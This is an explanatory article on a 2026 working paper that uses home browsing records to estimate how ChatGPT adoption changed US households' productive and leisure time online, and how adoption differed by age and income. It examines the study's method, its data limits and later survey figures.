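# Generative AI and productivity at home: the 2026 study of ChatGPT use in US households

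## What the study asked and what it reported

*The Household Impact of Generative AI*, a March 2026 working paper by the finance economists Michael Blank of Stanford, Gregor Schubert of UCLA and Miao Ben Zhang of USC, examines what changes at home when people start using generative AI, software that writes text, code or images on request. It focuses on ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied web-browsing records from home computers in about 200,000 US households. They concluded that households that adopted ChatGPT spent far more time on leisure websites and about as much time as before on websites for getting things done. They took this as a sign that online chores had become quicker, and estimated the gain at 76% to 176%. Younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT faster than older and poorer ones.

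The records run from 2021 to December 2024, so the results describe ChatGPT's first two years and the models available then. Schubert cautioned in a May 2026 conference talk, the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), that the models improve so quickly that any estimate is out of date almost immediately.

### Why look at the home

Most research on generative AI and productivity concerns paid work. Economists have studied consultants, programmers and call-centre agents with and without an AI tool, and have asked employees what they use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured use on the job across detailed occupations and tasks. Paid work is easier to study because employers record output and hours, while nobody keeps such records for household tasks such as comparing insurance policies.

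Generative AI use outside work is very common. The first draft of *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) cited a 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming in which 33.7% of all respondents had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4% of employed respondents had used it at work. It also cited a February 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 17% of US adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment, 17% to learn something new and 12% for a work task. The work figure is lower partly because many adults have no job; among employed adults, it was 20%. Surveys as late as November 2025 still found Americans more likely to use generative AI for personal research than in their jobs, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*.

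Blank explains in Stanford's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits* (2026) that a workplace has to make many changes at once, such as getting a team to agree on a chatbot, whereas a person at home only has to type a request. If the time savings at home are large, they won't be counted in most economic statistics, because gross domestic product leaves out most unpaid work.

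### What counts as production

Economists use the term household production for the unpaid work people do for themselves, such as paying bills, planning travel or helping a child with homework. The modern treatment goes back to Gary Becker's 1965 article "A Theory of the Allocation of Time", in which a household resembles a small factory that combines the goods it buys with its own time to produce things it wants. For example, a household uses tax software and an evening of work to file a return. Time is scarce, and an hour spent on one task can't be spent on another. A tool that shortens the tax work is therefore like a better machine in a factory, because the household can file the same return and spend the rest of the evening on something else.

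Margaret Reid's 1934 book *Economics of Household Production* set out a test that helps separate production from enjoyment. A task counts as production if someone else could do it for you. Filing a tax return and booking a flight both count, because an accountant or a travel agent could do them, but watching a film does not.

The three economists sorted websites using categories from research on how people spend their time. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* (Schubert, 2026) lists the productive tasks as education, childcare, non-market work, civic activities, shopping and personal health care. Leisure covers games, social media and other social activities, television, films and reading for personal interest. "Productive browsing" is time on websites that mainly serve productive tasks, and "leisure browsing" is time on websites that mainly serve leisure. Google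 counts as productive even when people use it to search for entertainment, while Instagram and ESPN count as leisure. YouTube is a mixed-use site because people use it both for practical tasks, such as learning to fix a tap, and for entertainment.

The study defines productive activity more broadly than Reid does. It counts education as productive, although studying fails Reid's test because a tutor cannot learn algebra for you. Accounts of the study mostly discuss chores, but education sites appear often around ChatGPT use, so the productive activity also includes students' coursework. The records contain only the time people spent on websites, not whether a trip went well or a student learned the algebra, so any claim about productivity has to come from an inference about how people divide their time.

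### The five results

Stanford reports that 16% of households had used ChatGPT at least once by late 2024. The share was 24% among households whose head was 34 or younger and 11% among those with older heads. Richer households were also ahead of poorer ones. Adoption became more uneven over time, with no sign that either the age gap or the income gap was closing.

A household's browsing before ChatGPT existed helped to predict whether it would adopt the tool. The economists scored each website by how many of its main activities a chatbot could take over, then calculated the share of each household's 2021 browsing time spent on the most replaceable sites, which they call the household's exposure. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed audience that this exposure came to about 11% of all browsing time. Households with more exposure took up ChatGPT at higher rates, as one would expect if people adopt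 a tool because they have a use for it.

The central result is that after adopters began using ChatGPT, leisure's share of their browsing time rose by 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by 21 points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, which is not the same as a percent change. For example, if leisure went from 20% of browsing to 51%, it would have risen by 31 points, or 155%. In the 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues found that a typical step up in exposure raised the chance of having tried ChatGPT by 1.0 percentage point, which they also describe as a 12% increase because only about 8% of households had tried it by then.

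The productive share of browsing can also fall when productive time stays the same. If a household goes from 60 productive minutes and 40 leisure minutes to 60 productive and 90 leisure, its productive share drops from 60% to 40%. The data showed a similar pattern. Total browsing rose, leisure browsing rose a great deal, and productive browsing time showed no detectable change. The estimated change in productive time is close to zero but has a wide margin of error.

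In the half-hour windows when households visited ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing went to productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than among similar households that did not use it. The researchers looked at these windows to test the explanation that people use ChatGPT mainly for fun, or alongside other fun. Stanford's examples of productive sites are IRS.gov and TurboTax during tax season, and the course platforms Canvas and Blackboard when someone was studying.

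The efficiency estimate combines these two findings. People who gain time online normally spend some of it on chores and more of it on enjoyment, since free time does little to increase the number of trips they need to plan or taxes they need to file. A large rise in leisure browsing should therefore come with at least some rise in productive browsing. Productive browsing did not rise, and since ChatGPT use clustered around productive tasks, the economists infer that those tasks had become faster. They use a model of time use to estimate the gain from the missing rise, and get a range of 76% to 176%. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed audience that the estimates are "very sensitive to various assumptions", though he added that they come out very large whatever one assumes. The range describes a scaled efficiency gain, which is the model's gain reduced by a parameter that describes people's preferences,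 and it does not convert directly into minutes saved on a tax return.

### From draft to headlines

The paper's findings changed between its two versions. In November 2025, Blank and colleagues wrote that adopting ChatGPT reduced households' productive browsing, with little change in total browsing. They gave no figure for efficiency and promised explicit calculations in later versions. In March 2026, they reported that productive browsing was unchanged and total browsing had increased, and they added the efficiency range. Between the two versions, they sorted more websites (about 160,000, up from 100,000) and redefined the period over which they measured exposure. The adoption figure also changed, from 14% of households at the end of 2024 to 16%.

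Both versions interpret their results as showing that ChatGPT made productive tasks more efficient. That interpretation can fit either a fall or no change in productive browsing. If total time online is fixed, doing chores faster should reduce the time spent on them, but if total time online grows, the increase can offset that reduction. The interpretation therefore depends on the study's model at least as much as on the browsing records.

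The universities then publicized the paper. Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?* (2026) appeared in April, and USC Marshall's *New Research Reveals AI Is Boosting Productivity at Home* followed on 29 April. Schubert spoke in Atlanta on 19 May, and Stanford Graduate School of Business ran its own story on 6 August, still using the March figures. These accounts report the main numbers accurately but are less precise about the details. USC Marshall describes ChatGPT users as 76% to 176% more efficient than non-users, which sounds as if researchers had timed both groups on the same tasks. The August story gives only the top of the range. Stanford wrote in April that users spent their spare time "relaxing with friends", which browsing records from a home computer cannot show. UCLA Anderson Review is more careful, noting that the researchers could not see smartphone use and that they discourage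 conclusions about people's unpaid hours as a whole.

### Log points and instruments

Much of the paper's arithmetic is in log points, which are hundredths of a unit of natural logarithm. Small changes in log points are close to percentage changes, so a rise of 5 log points is a rise of 5.1%. The difference is greater for large changes, and a rise of 100 log points is a rise of about 172%. Economists like the unit because successive changes can be added together. A rise of 100 log points followed by a fall of 100 returns a quantity to its starting value, whereas a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves it at three quarters of that value.

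The March paper estimates that adopting ChatGPT raised a household's leisure browsing by 151 log points, to roughly four and a half times what it would have been without ChatGPT. The top of the efficiency range, 176%, is equivalent to about 101 log points. The browsing estimate is startling, and how far to believe it depends on how the economists separated the effect of ChatGPT from everything else going on in people's lives.

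Comparing users with non-users would not isolate ChatGPT's effect. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the chatbot did not cause the job search. Researchers usually address this problem with an instrument, a factor that shifts adoption and is assumed to affect the outcome only through adoption.

Suppose you want to know how much a gym membership increases exercise. Members exercise more than non-members, but they were probably keener on exercise before they joined. You could use distance from the gym as an instrument. Suppose 30% of people who live nearby join, compared with 10% of those who live far away, and the nearby group exercises 20 minutes a week more on average. If distance affects exercise only through membership, the 20 extra members per hundred people must account for the whole difference, so membership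 adds 100 minutes a week for each of them.

The assumption that distance affects exercise only through gym membership may be wrong. If keen exercisers choose to live near gyms, the calculation attributes to membership some exercise they would have done anyway, and the data alone cannot rule this out. The division also magnifies errors, so an error of 5 minutes in the average becomes an error of 25 minutes in the answer. The answer applies to people whose decision to join depends on distance, who may differ from those who would join anyway.

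In the household study, exposure serves the same purpose as distance. Households that spent more of their browsing time in 2021 on sites ChatGPT could later replace were more likely to adopt it. The economists assume that, without ChatGPT, these households would have changed their browsing between 2022 and 2024 in the same way as less exposed households of similar age, income and region. A household whose student finished school in those years would weaken that assumption, because education sites rank high on exposure and the student would probably study less after graduation even without ChatGPT. The economists partly address this problem by adjusting for the broad kinds of website each household used in 2021.

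## How browsing records became measures of tasks, exposure and adoption

Exposure, adoption and the split between productive and leisure browsing all come from one source, a log of the websites that people visited on their home computers. The log belongs to Comscore, a US company that measures website audiences. Households install a Comscore program that records their browsing in return for free software or similar rewards.

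In an invented example, a couple in their late forties in Ohio share one laptop with their daughter, who is in high school. When she opens the flashcard site Quizlet, Comscore's program records the address, the time and how many seconds she stays. Comscore discards visits shorter than three seconds, ends a session after 30 minutes without activity and removes traffic that looks automated. It adds the household's income bracket, the age bracket of the household head, the city and the number of people at home. The record identifies the laptop, not the person using it, so the daughter's homework counts as browsing by a household whose head is 48. If the parents also own a desktop without the program, their activity on it isn't recorded.

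Other researchers use the same panel because it captures real people. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), for example, used it to separate readers from the automated programs that inflate publishers' traffic counts. For the household study, the bigger advantage is that the records start before ChatGPT existed, so the economists can compare browsing on the same laptop before and after. Surveys would have to rely on people's memory of how they browsed in 2021, and a chatbot company's logs don't show what its users do on other sites. Blank and colleagues also obtained the raw records, which list every address in order. The version most academics use covers about 50,000 households a year and gives only one main site per session.

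### From 303,244 computers to 42,886

The raw data covered 303,244 computers. The economists then removed those that were unsuitable for studying life at home or had too little information.

| Stage | Computers left |
|---|---|
| All computers in the data | 303,244 |
| After removing work computers | 291,649 |
| After removing households without demographic data | 243,650 |
| After removing computers with under an hour of browsing from July 2021 to June 2022 | 199,783 |
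| In the estimates of ChatGPT's effect | 42,886 |

The paper's main text and appendix describe the browsing filter differently. The main text requires a household to have browsing in at least six months of 2021 and in at least one month after ChatGPT's release, while the one-hour rule appears in the appendix. The appendix window matches the baseline year of the November 2025 draft, so the wording may be left over from that draft. The difference matters because exposure is meant to measure a household's habits, and an hour of browsing is a poor guide to them.

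The "200,000 households" in the headlines are the 199,783 households. The estimates of ChatGPT's effect and the adoption rates by age and income each use about a fifth of them, because they require data from computers still in the panel in 2024, and households left quickly. In the draft, Blank and colleagues based their adoption estimates on 131,283 computers for December 2023 and only 47,383 for December 2024.

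The Ohio family therefore stays in the main results only if it keeps the program running on the same laptop for about three years. A household that buys a new computer probably drops out. Such households may be keener on technology than the rest, or may have had an older machine, so it is hard to say which way losing them biases the results.

The panel also differs from the country in age and income. People aged 45 to 54 head 38.6% of its households, compared with 17.7% of internet-using households in the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey. The age group with the largest shortfall is 65 and over, which heads 13.5% of households in the panel and 24.9% in the census sample. Panel incomes cluster at the low and high ends, with households earning between $60,000 and $200,000 making up a quarter of the panel but half of the census sample.

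The economists correct for this by giving a household less weight if its group is too common in the panel and more if its group is too rare. If they adjusted for age alone, each household in the 45-to-54 group would count as 0.46 of a household (17.7 divided by 38.6), and each household in the oldest group as 1.84. The actual weights adjust for age and income together but can't correct for anything else. A 70-year-old who accepts tracking software in exchange for a free program may not browse like other 70-year-olds, and weighting makes that person count for more.

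### Labelling 160,000 websites

To relate a browsing record, such as 1,500 seconds on quizlet.com, to household production, the economists had to determine what the site is for. They used GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller language models, to do this for about 160,000 domains, which cover more than 95% of internet use.

For each domain, a program first collected the title, description and keywords that the site's owner had written into the page's code. GPT-4.1 mini used these to write a short description of the site and list the five main things people do there. If the page had no usable text, the model relied on its training. In response to a second prompt, the model classified the site as mainly productive, mainly for leisure, or web infrastructure, such as an advertising network, and separately indicated whether it was mixed-use.

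The prompt lists paid work among the productive uses. The data exclude employers' computers, but some people do their jobs on their own laptops, so productive browsing includes some paid work as well as household production. If ChatGPT helps a freelancer prepare invoices faster, the study counts that as a gain at home.

To check the labels, two members of Blank's team labelled the 70 most-viewed domains by hand, then adjusted the prompt until the model's answers largely agreed with theirs. This is a weaker test than one on fresh sites, because they tuned the prompt to the same 70 domains on which they measured agreement. But it covers the most heavily used sites. Google, YouTube, MSN, Yahoo, Amazon, Bing and Facebook accounted for 46% of all browsing time in 2021.

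They also matched each site's activities to the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day, and used an existing scheme to sort those categories into production and leisure. The two methods gave very similar labels for the sites that could be matched, but many online activities had no good counterpart in the survey. Both methods start from the same list of five activities, so a mistake in that list would affect both.

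Some labels look odd. Playtika, a gaming company, is labeled mixed-use. Microsoft's live.com, which hosts Outlook email, is labeled productive, although the economists give email providers as an example of mixed use. These sites account for little browsing time, so errors on them probably matter less than the decisions about Google and YouTube.

### What Google and YouTube do to the categories

Sites that the study labeled productive took up about 55% of browsing time in 2021, mixed-use sites about 27% and leisure sites about 12%, excluding adult content. Google accounted for a quarter of the productive time, and YouTube accounted for half of the mixed-use time.

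*AI, household time, and productivity* (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026) restates Reid's test for household production, which is whether someone else could do the task, and adds that this "someone else" might be an algorithm. The test applies to activities, and people do many of them on Google. Suppose the father in Ohio used to spend 20 minutes on Google searching for a film to watch and now spends two asking ChatGPT. The study counts time on both sites as productive, so it records 18 fewer productive minutes, although no chore became quicker. An error like this makes the gain in productive tasks look too large.

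The opposite error is also possible. If the family uses extra free time to look up football scores and celebrity news, its Google time goes up. The study counts this time as productive, which could hide a real saving on chores. Sorting searches by topic would help show which error is larger. Nicolas Padilla and colleagues did something close to this in a 2025 study that Blank and colleagues cite. They found that Google searches for information fell after people adopted chatbots, but searches to reach a particular site did not fall.

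The two versions of the paper treat YouTube differently. In the November 2025 draft, Blank and colleagues put almost nothing in the mixed-use category, which made up about 0.2% of non-users' browsing in their comparisons with ChatGPT sessions. YouTube is too big to fit in that category, so it must have had another label, most likely leisure. The March version counts YouTube as neither productive nor leisure. This is sensible, but it makes the leisure result depend on a fairly small category. Time on mixed-use sites did not rise detectably after adoption, so counting YouTube as leisure would probably shrink the estimated rise in leisure.

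### The exposure score

To measure exposure, the economists asked GPT-4.1 mini whether a person could replace each of a site's five activities "partially or completely" with ChatGPT. They gave it a list of 15 kinds of task that a chatbot can do, from translation and grammar checks to trip planning and beginner tutorials. They drew the list from Anthropic's data on how people used its chatbot Claude, and added the image and voice features that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in September 2023. The browsing data dates from 2021, but the list is more recent and includes some abilities that ChatGPT did not yet have in 2022. This does not favour one household over another, since the same list applies to all of them.

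Each site gets a score from 0 to 5, the number of its activities that ChatGPT could at least partly replace. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time on sites that score 4 or 5:

Exposure of household *i* = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ × 1[Eⱼ ∈ {4, 5}]

Here φᵢⱼ is the share of household *i*'s browsing time spent on site *j*, and Eⱼ is the site's score. The bracketed term equals 1 if the score is 4 or 5 and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds up the results over all sites. Suppose the Ohio family spent 400 hours online in 2021, on just four sites. The hours in this table are invented, but the scores come from the study.

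| Site | Hours | Share of time | Score | Adds to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 200 | 50% | 3 | 0 |
| YouTube | 160 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Quizlet | 30 | 7.5% | 5 | 7.5% |
| Indeed (job search) | 10 | 2.5% | 4 | 2.5% |

The family's exposure is 10%, close to the study's average of 10.7%. Half of its time went to Google, which many people would name first as a rival to ChatGPT, but none of that time counts toward its exposure. If GPT-4.1 mini had judged one more Google activity replaceable, the family's exposure would have risen to 60%.

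The economists count a site as replaceable only if it scores at least 4, because changing habits takes effort and they expect people to switch only when ChatGPT can do most of what a site offers. Without this threshold, the measure would count three fifths of the family's Google time and one fifth of its YouTube time, and the family's exposure would be 47.5%. By that looser measure, 39% of browsing activity across all households is replaceable. The threshold excludes most of that activity. The sites that meet it include Wikipedia, Quizlet, the homework site MathXL, the online-course provider Edgenuity, Indeed and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, so a highly exposed household is likely to contain a student, a job-seeker or someone doing their own taxes.

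In the March estimates, the economists use the logarithm of exposure, so a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. Zero has no logarithm, which may be why the main estimates include about 1,000 fewer households than a simpler comparison in the appendix that does not use exposure.

In their survey of workers, Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores like these explain some of the variation in AI use across occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted AI. People who do nearly the same things often make different choices about AI, and researchers could not tell why from their browsing history. An imprecise score can still serve as an instrument if it predicts adoption strongly enough.

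### One visit makes an adopter

The Ohio family counts as an adopter from the first time anyone visits ChatGPT on the tracked laptop, even if nobody goes back. The economists chose this rule because a household that stops visiting the ChatGPT website may have moved to the phone app or another chatbot, and they didn't want to count it as having stopped using AI.

A drawback of the adoption measure is that it counts a single visit as much as daily use. In the draft, Blank and colleagues also counted regular users, meaning households that used ChatGPT in consecutive months. At the end of 2024, 6.3% of households were regular users, while 14.0% had tried ChatGPT at least once. The March version instead reports time, and ChatGPT took 0.40% of all browsing in the last quarter of 2024. Spread over the 16.3% of households that had ever used it, this is about 2.5% of an adopter's browsing, or a minute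 and a half in each hour.

Counting one-time visitors as adopters makes the average effect smaller than the effect on regular users, so a very large average is harder to believe. The estimated average rise in leisure browsing is 151 log points. If half of the adopters tried ChatGPT once and didn't change their browsing, the other half would need a rise of about 302 log points, or roughly twentyfold, to produce that average.

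### What the tracked computer misses

The largest gap in the browsing records is phone use. Someone who uses ChatGPT only on a phone looks like a non-adopter, and surveys suggest that the study misses many users. In the 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of people who had used generative AI outside work was about twice the share of households that the study counts as ChatGPT adopters. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, found in November 2026 that 75% of American adults had ever used generative AI, and puts the share two years earlier at 45% (CCIA 2026). These surveys should give higher figures because they count every AI tool on every device. But they also count individuals, while a household needs only one user to count as an adopter, which should raise the study's figure relative to theirs.

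These hidden users make ChatGPT's effect look smaller in a simple comparison of users and non-users, because some of the supposed non-users are users, but they can make the study's causal estimate too large. Like the gym calculation, that estimate divides a change in behaviour by a change in adoption. A typical step up in exposure brings about 25 more households per thousand to ChatGPT on the tracked computer. Suppose it also brings in another 25 who use ChatGPT only on their phones, and that all 50 change how they browse at home. The calculation divides the whole change among the 25 recorded households, so the estimated effect on each is twice the true one. The true rise in leisure browsing would then be about 76 log points, which would bring it to a little more than double its original level instead of four and a half times. Hidden use unrelated to exposure would not inflate the estimate.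 Blank and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate total AI use, and this is one reason to suspect that they overestimate its effect per household.

The lack of phone data also distorts the browsing totals. If the mother in Ohio used to look up recipes on the laptop and now asks the ChatGPT app in the kitchen, her productive time on the laptop falls even if she spends just as long on the task. The study would count this as greater efficiency. The leisure estimate could be too high or too low. A family that switches from watching television on a phone to watching on the laptop would appear to have gained leisure, while one that spends its new free time scrolling on a phone would appear to have gained none.

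Other chatbots probably made less difference in these years. Most panel members who used an alternative, such as Claude or Google's Bard, had tried ChatGPT first, so the study already counts them as adopters. AI inside search engines is harder to deal with. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) points out that search companies have started to put AI-generated summaries next to their ordinary results. When a household gets an AI answer this way on Google, the study records only a Google search. If exposed households see more of these summaries, the study exaggerates ChatGPT's effect, as it does when phone use is hidden. If the summaries save every household the same amount of time, comparing more and less exposed households misses that part of AI's benefit.

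The data also omit use at work, because the economists removed employers' computers. An accountant who uses ChatGPT all day at the office but never on the family laptop counts as a non-adopter. If the accountant also plans the family holiday at the office, the laptop shows less productive browsing and no ChatGPT visit. This inflates the estimate only if more exposed households are also more likely to use ChatGPT at work for their errands.

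## Who used ChatGPT at home, by age and income

By the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, 9.3% of households had visited it at least once on the computer that Comscore tracked. By the end of 2024, 16.3% had. Blank and colleagues report that ChatGPT's share of all browsing time nearly tripled during 2024, from 0.14%. That share grew faster than the number of adopters, so the average adopter was using ChatGPT more.

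Adoption differed a lot between groups:

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| Low income (under $40,000) | 7.1% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Middle income ($40,000 to $100,000) | 8.1% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| High income (over $100,000) | 12.0% | 15.3% | 20.3% |
| Head aged 18 to 34 | 14.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| Head aged 35 to 54 | 11.3% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
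| Head aged 55 or over | 6.3% | 7.9% | 10.6% |

Stanford gives two of the boundaries, age 34 for the youngest household heads and $100,000 for high incomes. The other two, age 55 and $40,000, are inferences from the number of households in each group. The income boundaries fit well, since the rates for the three income groups, weighted by their shares of the census sample, average 16.3%, the same as the overall rate.

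Stanford's comparison of 24% with 11% is between the youngest and oldest groups. Use among households with heads aged 35 to 54 was only three points lower than in the youngest group, and the big drop comes somewhere around age 55. For all households with heads over 34, the figure is about 15%.

One reason may be that middle-aged parents often share a computer with their children. If only the daughter in the Ohio family uses ChatGPT, the household still counts as an adopter with a 48-year-old head. Most retired couples have no teenager at home whose use would count this way. So the table doesn't show how many 48-year-olds use ChatGPT themselves, and the gap between middle-aged and young adults could be larger than the gap between their households.

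Adoption was six points higher in high-income households than in middle-income ones, but only one point lower in low-income households. It was especially high in households earning over $200,000. The lowest income bands adopted more than their incomes would predict. Blank and colleagues attribute this to students and recent graduates, who often have low incomes and adopt at high rates.

If that explanation is right, the table understates how much income matters among people of the same age. A 22-year-old student living on $15,000 raises the low-income average, but that student's use of ChatGPT is a poor guide to use by a 50-year-old cleaner on $30,000. You could check by comparing income bands only among households whose heads are 45 to 54, few of whom are students.

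### Whether the gaps widened

Accounts of the study agree that the divide is growing, though whether they are right depends on how the gap is measured. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert wrote that the gaps were "if anything, getting larger over time", with no sign of catching up. Stanford reported in April that the divide was widening. UCLA Anderson Review went further and described the gap as "growing rapidly".

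| | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High income minus low income | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |
| High income divided by low income | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Youngest minus oldest | 7.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Youngest divided by oldest | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The age and income gaps both grew in percentage points. The high-income and low-income groups each contain more than 13,000 households, so chance is unlikely to explain the growth. The ratio between age groups hardly changed, but the ratio of high-income to low-income adoption fell, because low-income adoption rose by 87% over the year and high-income adoption rose by 69%.

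The measures disagree because of the way new technologies usually spread. Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when few people are left to start. Suppose two groups follow exactly the same curve, but one group is always a year behind. The numbers here are invented and rounded:

| Year | Early group | Late group | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
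|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | 23 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The late group stays one year behind throughout, but the gap in percentage points triples and then shrinks back, while the ratio falls every year. A study that ended in year 3 would therefore find a widening divide, although one that began in year 4 would find it closing. The household data stop at 16% adoption, which is probably on the early part of the curve, where the gap in points grows even if no group is falling further behind.

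The odds ratio avoids this problem. A group's odds are its number of users divided by its number of non-users, so a group with 20% adoption has odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the early group's odds divided by the late group's. It stays constant if both groups follow the same logistic (S-shaped) curve a fixed time apart, and it falls towards 1 if the late group is catching up.

In the study, the odds ratio between high-income and low-income households was 1.8 in late 2023, 1.9 in mid-2024 and 1.7 in late 2024. Between the youngest and oldest groups, it rose from 2.4 to 2.6 and then 2.7 over the same period. The income gap seems to have stayed roughly constant, and the age gap may have widened slightly. Schubert's remark that nobody was catching up fits these figures better than claims of a rapidly growing gap.

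The clearest change was among households with heads aged 35 to 54. Their lead over the oldest group in ChatGPT use grew from 5.0 percentage points in late 2023 to 10.4 a year later, and the odds ratio between the two groups rose from 1.9 to 2.2. They stayed about three points behind the youngest group. The gap between low-income and middle-income households was one point at both dates, so the only income gap that widened in points was between high-income households and everyone else.

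The gap in percentage points is the right measure of how unequally a benefit is spread at a given moment. If ChatGPT saves every adopting household the same amount of time, a seven-point gap means that seven more households per hundred get that saving in one group than in the other, whatever the shape of the adoption curve. The ratio is useful for comparing how likely groups are to adopt when few people have, but it has to approach 1 once nearly everyone has adopted, so a falling ratio is weak evidence that a lagging group is doing better.

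Low-income households were nine or ten months behind high-income households in using ChatGPT. They reached 13.3% in late 2024, a level that high-income households had passed early that year. The oldest group was more than a year behind the youngest. Its rate was 10.6% in late 2024, still below the 14.1% that the youngest group had reached in late 2023.

### Age since 2024

Chatbot use has grown a lot since the study's data end. The most detailed later figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, for which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. They asked individuals about their use on any device, so their figures include the phone use that Comscore's program missed. About half of adults (49%) said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, up from 33% in summer 2024. CCIA's figure of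 75% is broader because it counts people who have ever used any generative AI.

Pew has asked about ChatGPT by name since 2023, and this gives a longer series:

| Adults who use ChatGPT | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Youngest minus oldest | Youngest divided by oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% | 29 points | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% | 37 points | 7.2 |
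| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% | 48 points | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 42 points | 3.2 |

These figures follow much the same pattern as the invented example. The gap in percentage points grew for two years and then shrank, while the ratio fell throughout. The odds ratio between the youngest and oldest adults was about 12 in each of the first three years, so by that measure people over 65 were neither catching up nor falling further behind. In 2026 it fell below 7.

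That drop suggests older people are catching up, but part of it may come from a change Pew made to its question in the same year. Until 2025, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" It now reports the share who "ever use" it, and someone who tried it once in 2023 and gave up might not count themselves. If more young people than old had tried it and stopped, the new wording would narrow the gap by itself. But the wording alone probably doesn't explain why reported use among people over 65 nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%.

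The narrowing of the age gap from 48 to 42 points is less certain than the fall in the ratio. It could be chance, because Pew's margin of error is 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 3.0 for those over 65. For chatbots of any kind, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 43 points in both 2024 and 2026. Use rose by 11 points in both groups, from 55% to 66% among the youngest and from 12% to 23% among the oldest.

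People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with those under 30 in chatbot use. The gap shrank from 14 points in 2024 to 5 in 2026, while their lead over people older than 65 grew from 29 points to 38. In the household data, the gap between the middle and oldest age groups was already widening during 2024.

Daily use varies more by age than occasional use does. About a third of adults under 50 use a chatbot every day, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those 65 and over. Among people who use chatbots at all, roughly half of those under 30 and three in ten of those over 65 use one daily. Pew published no matching figures by age for 2024, so it isn't clear whether the age gap in daily use has grown or shrunk.

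In the first version of the household study, Blank and colleagues found that regular use more than doubled during 2024, from 3.0% of households. It grew faster than first-time use, so people were not just trying ChatGPT once out of curiosity. Throughout the period, households earning over $200,000 were more likely than others to become regular users.

What people do with chatbots outside work also varies by age:

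| Adults who use chatbots for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| Fun or entertainment | 33% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 34% | 34% | 18% | 5% |
| Diet and fitness information | 30% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

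These differences partly reflect how many people in each group use chatbots. Among chatbot users, nearly half of those over 65 ask for medical advice, compared with about four in ten of those under 30. About three in ten of the older users use chatbots for fun, compared with about half of the younger ones. These figures are rough, because the survey included only about 300 chatbot users over 65, but they suggest that older users are at least as likely as younger users to use chatbots for practical matters. Pew did not ask where people were or why they were searching, so the information searches will include some done for work.

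Tracking only ChatGPT probably makes the study exaggerate the age gap slightly. In Pew's 2026 figures, 23% of people over 65 use some chatbot and 19% use ChatGPT, so a count of ChatGPT users would miss about one in six chatbot users over 65, compared with about one in thirteen under 30. Use of Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its own software, varies much less with age, at 17% of adults under 30 and 10% of those over 65.

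Surveys of older people give very different totals depending on what they count. AgeTech Collaborative's *The tech habits defining adults 50 plus in 2026* (2026) put the use of generative AI apps among people aged 50 and over at 10% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. Pew's ChatGPT figures for the same age range are higher but grew at a similar pace. The Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (2026) reported that eight in ten people over 50 had used "some form of AI". AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans, asked about AI of every kind, which may include tools people use without choosing to, such as AI summaries in search results. In Pew's survey, 38% of people over 65 read such summaries, while 23% use chatbots.

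Some national surveys leave out the oldest adults, the group furthest behind in adoption. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in late 2024, which is a useful baseline for the working-age population.

### Income since 2024

There is less evidence on income. In February 2026, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. Gottfried and colleagues defined middle income as about $51,900 to $155,600 for a household of three, after adjusting for local living costs. As in the household study, the gap between the middle and upper groups (17 points) was larger than the gap between the lower and middle groups (8 points).

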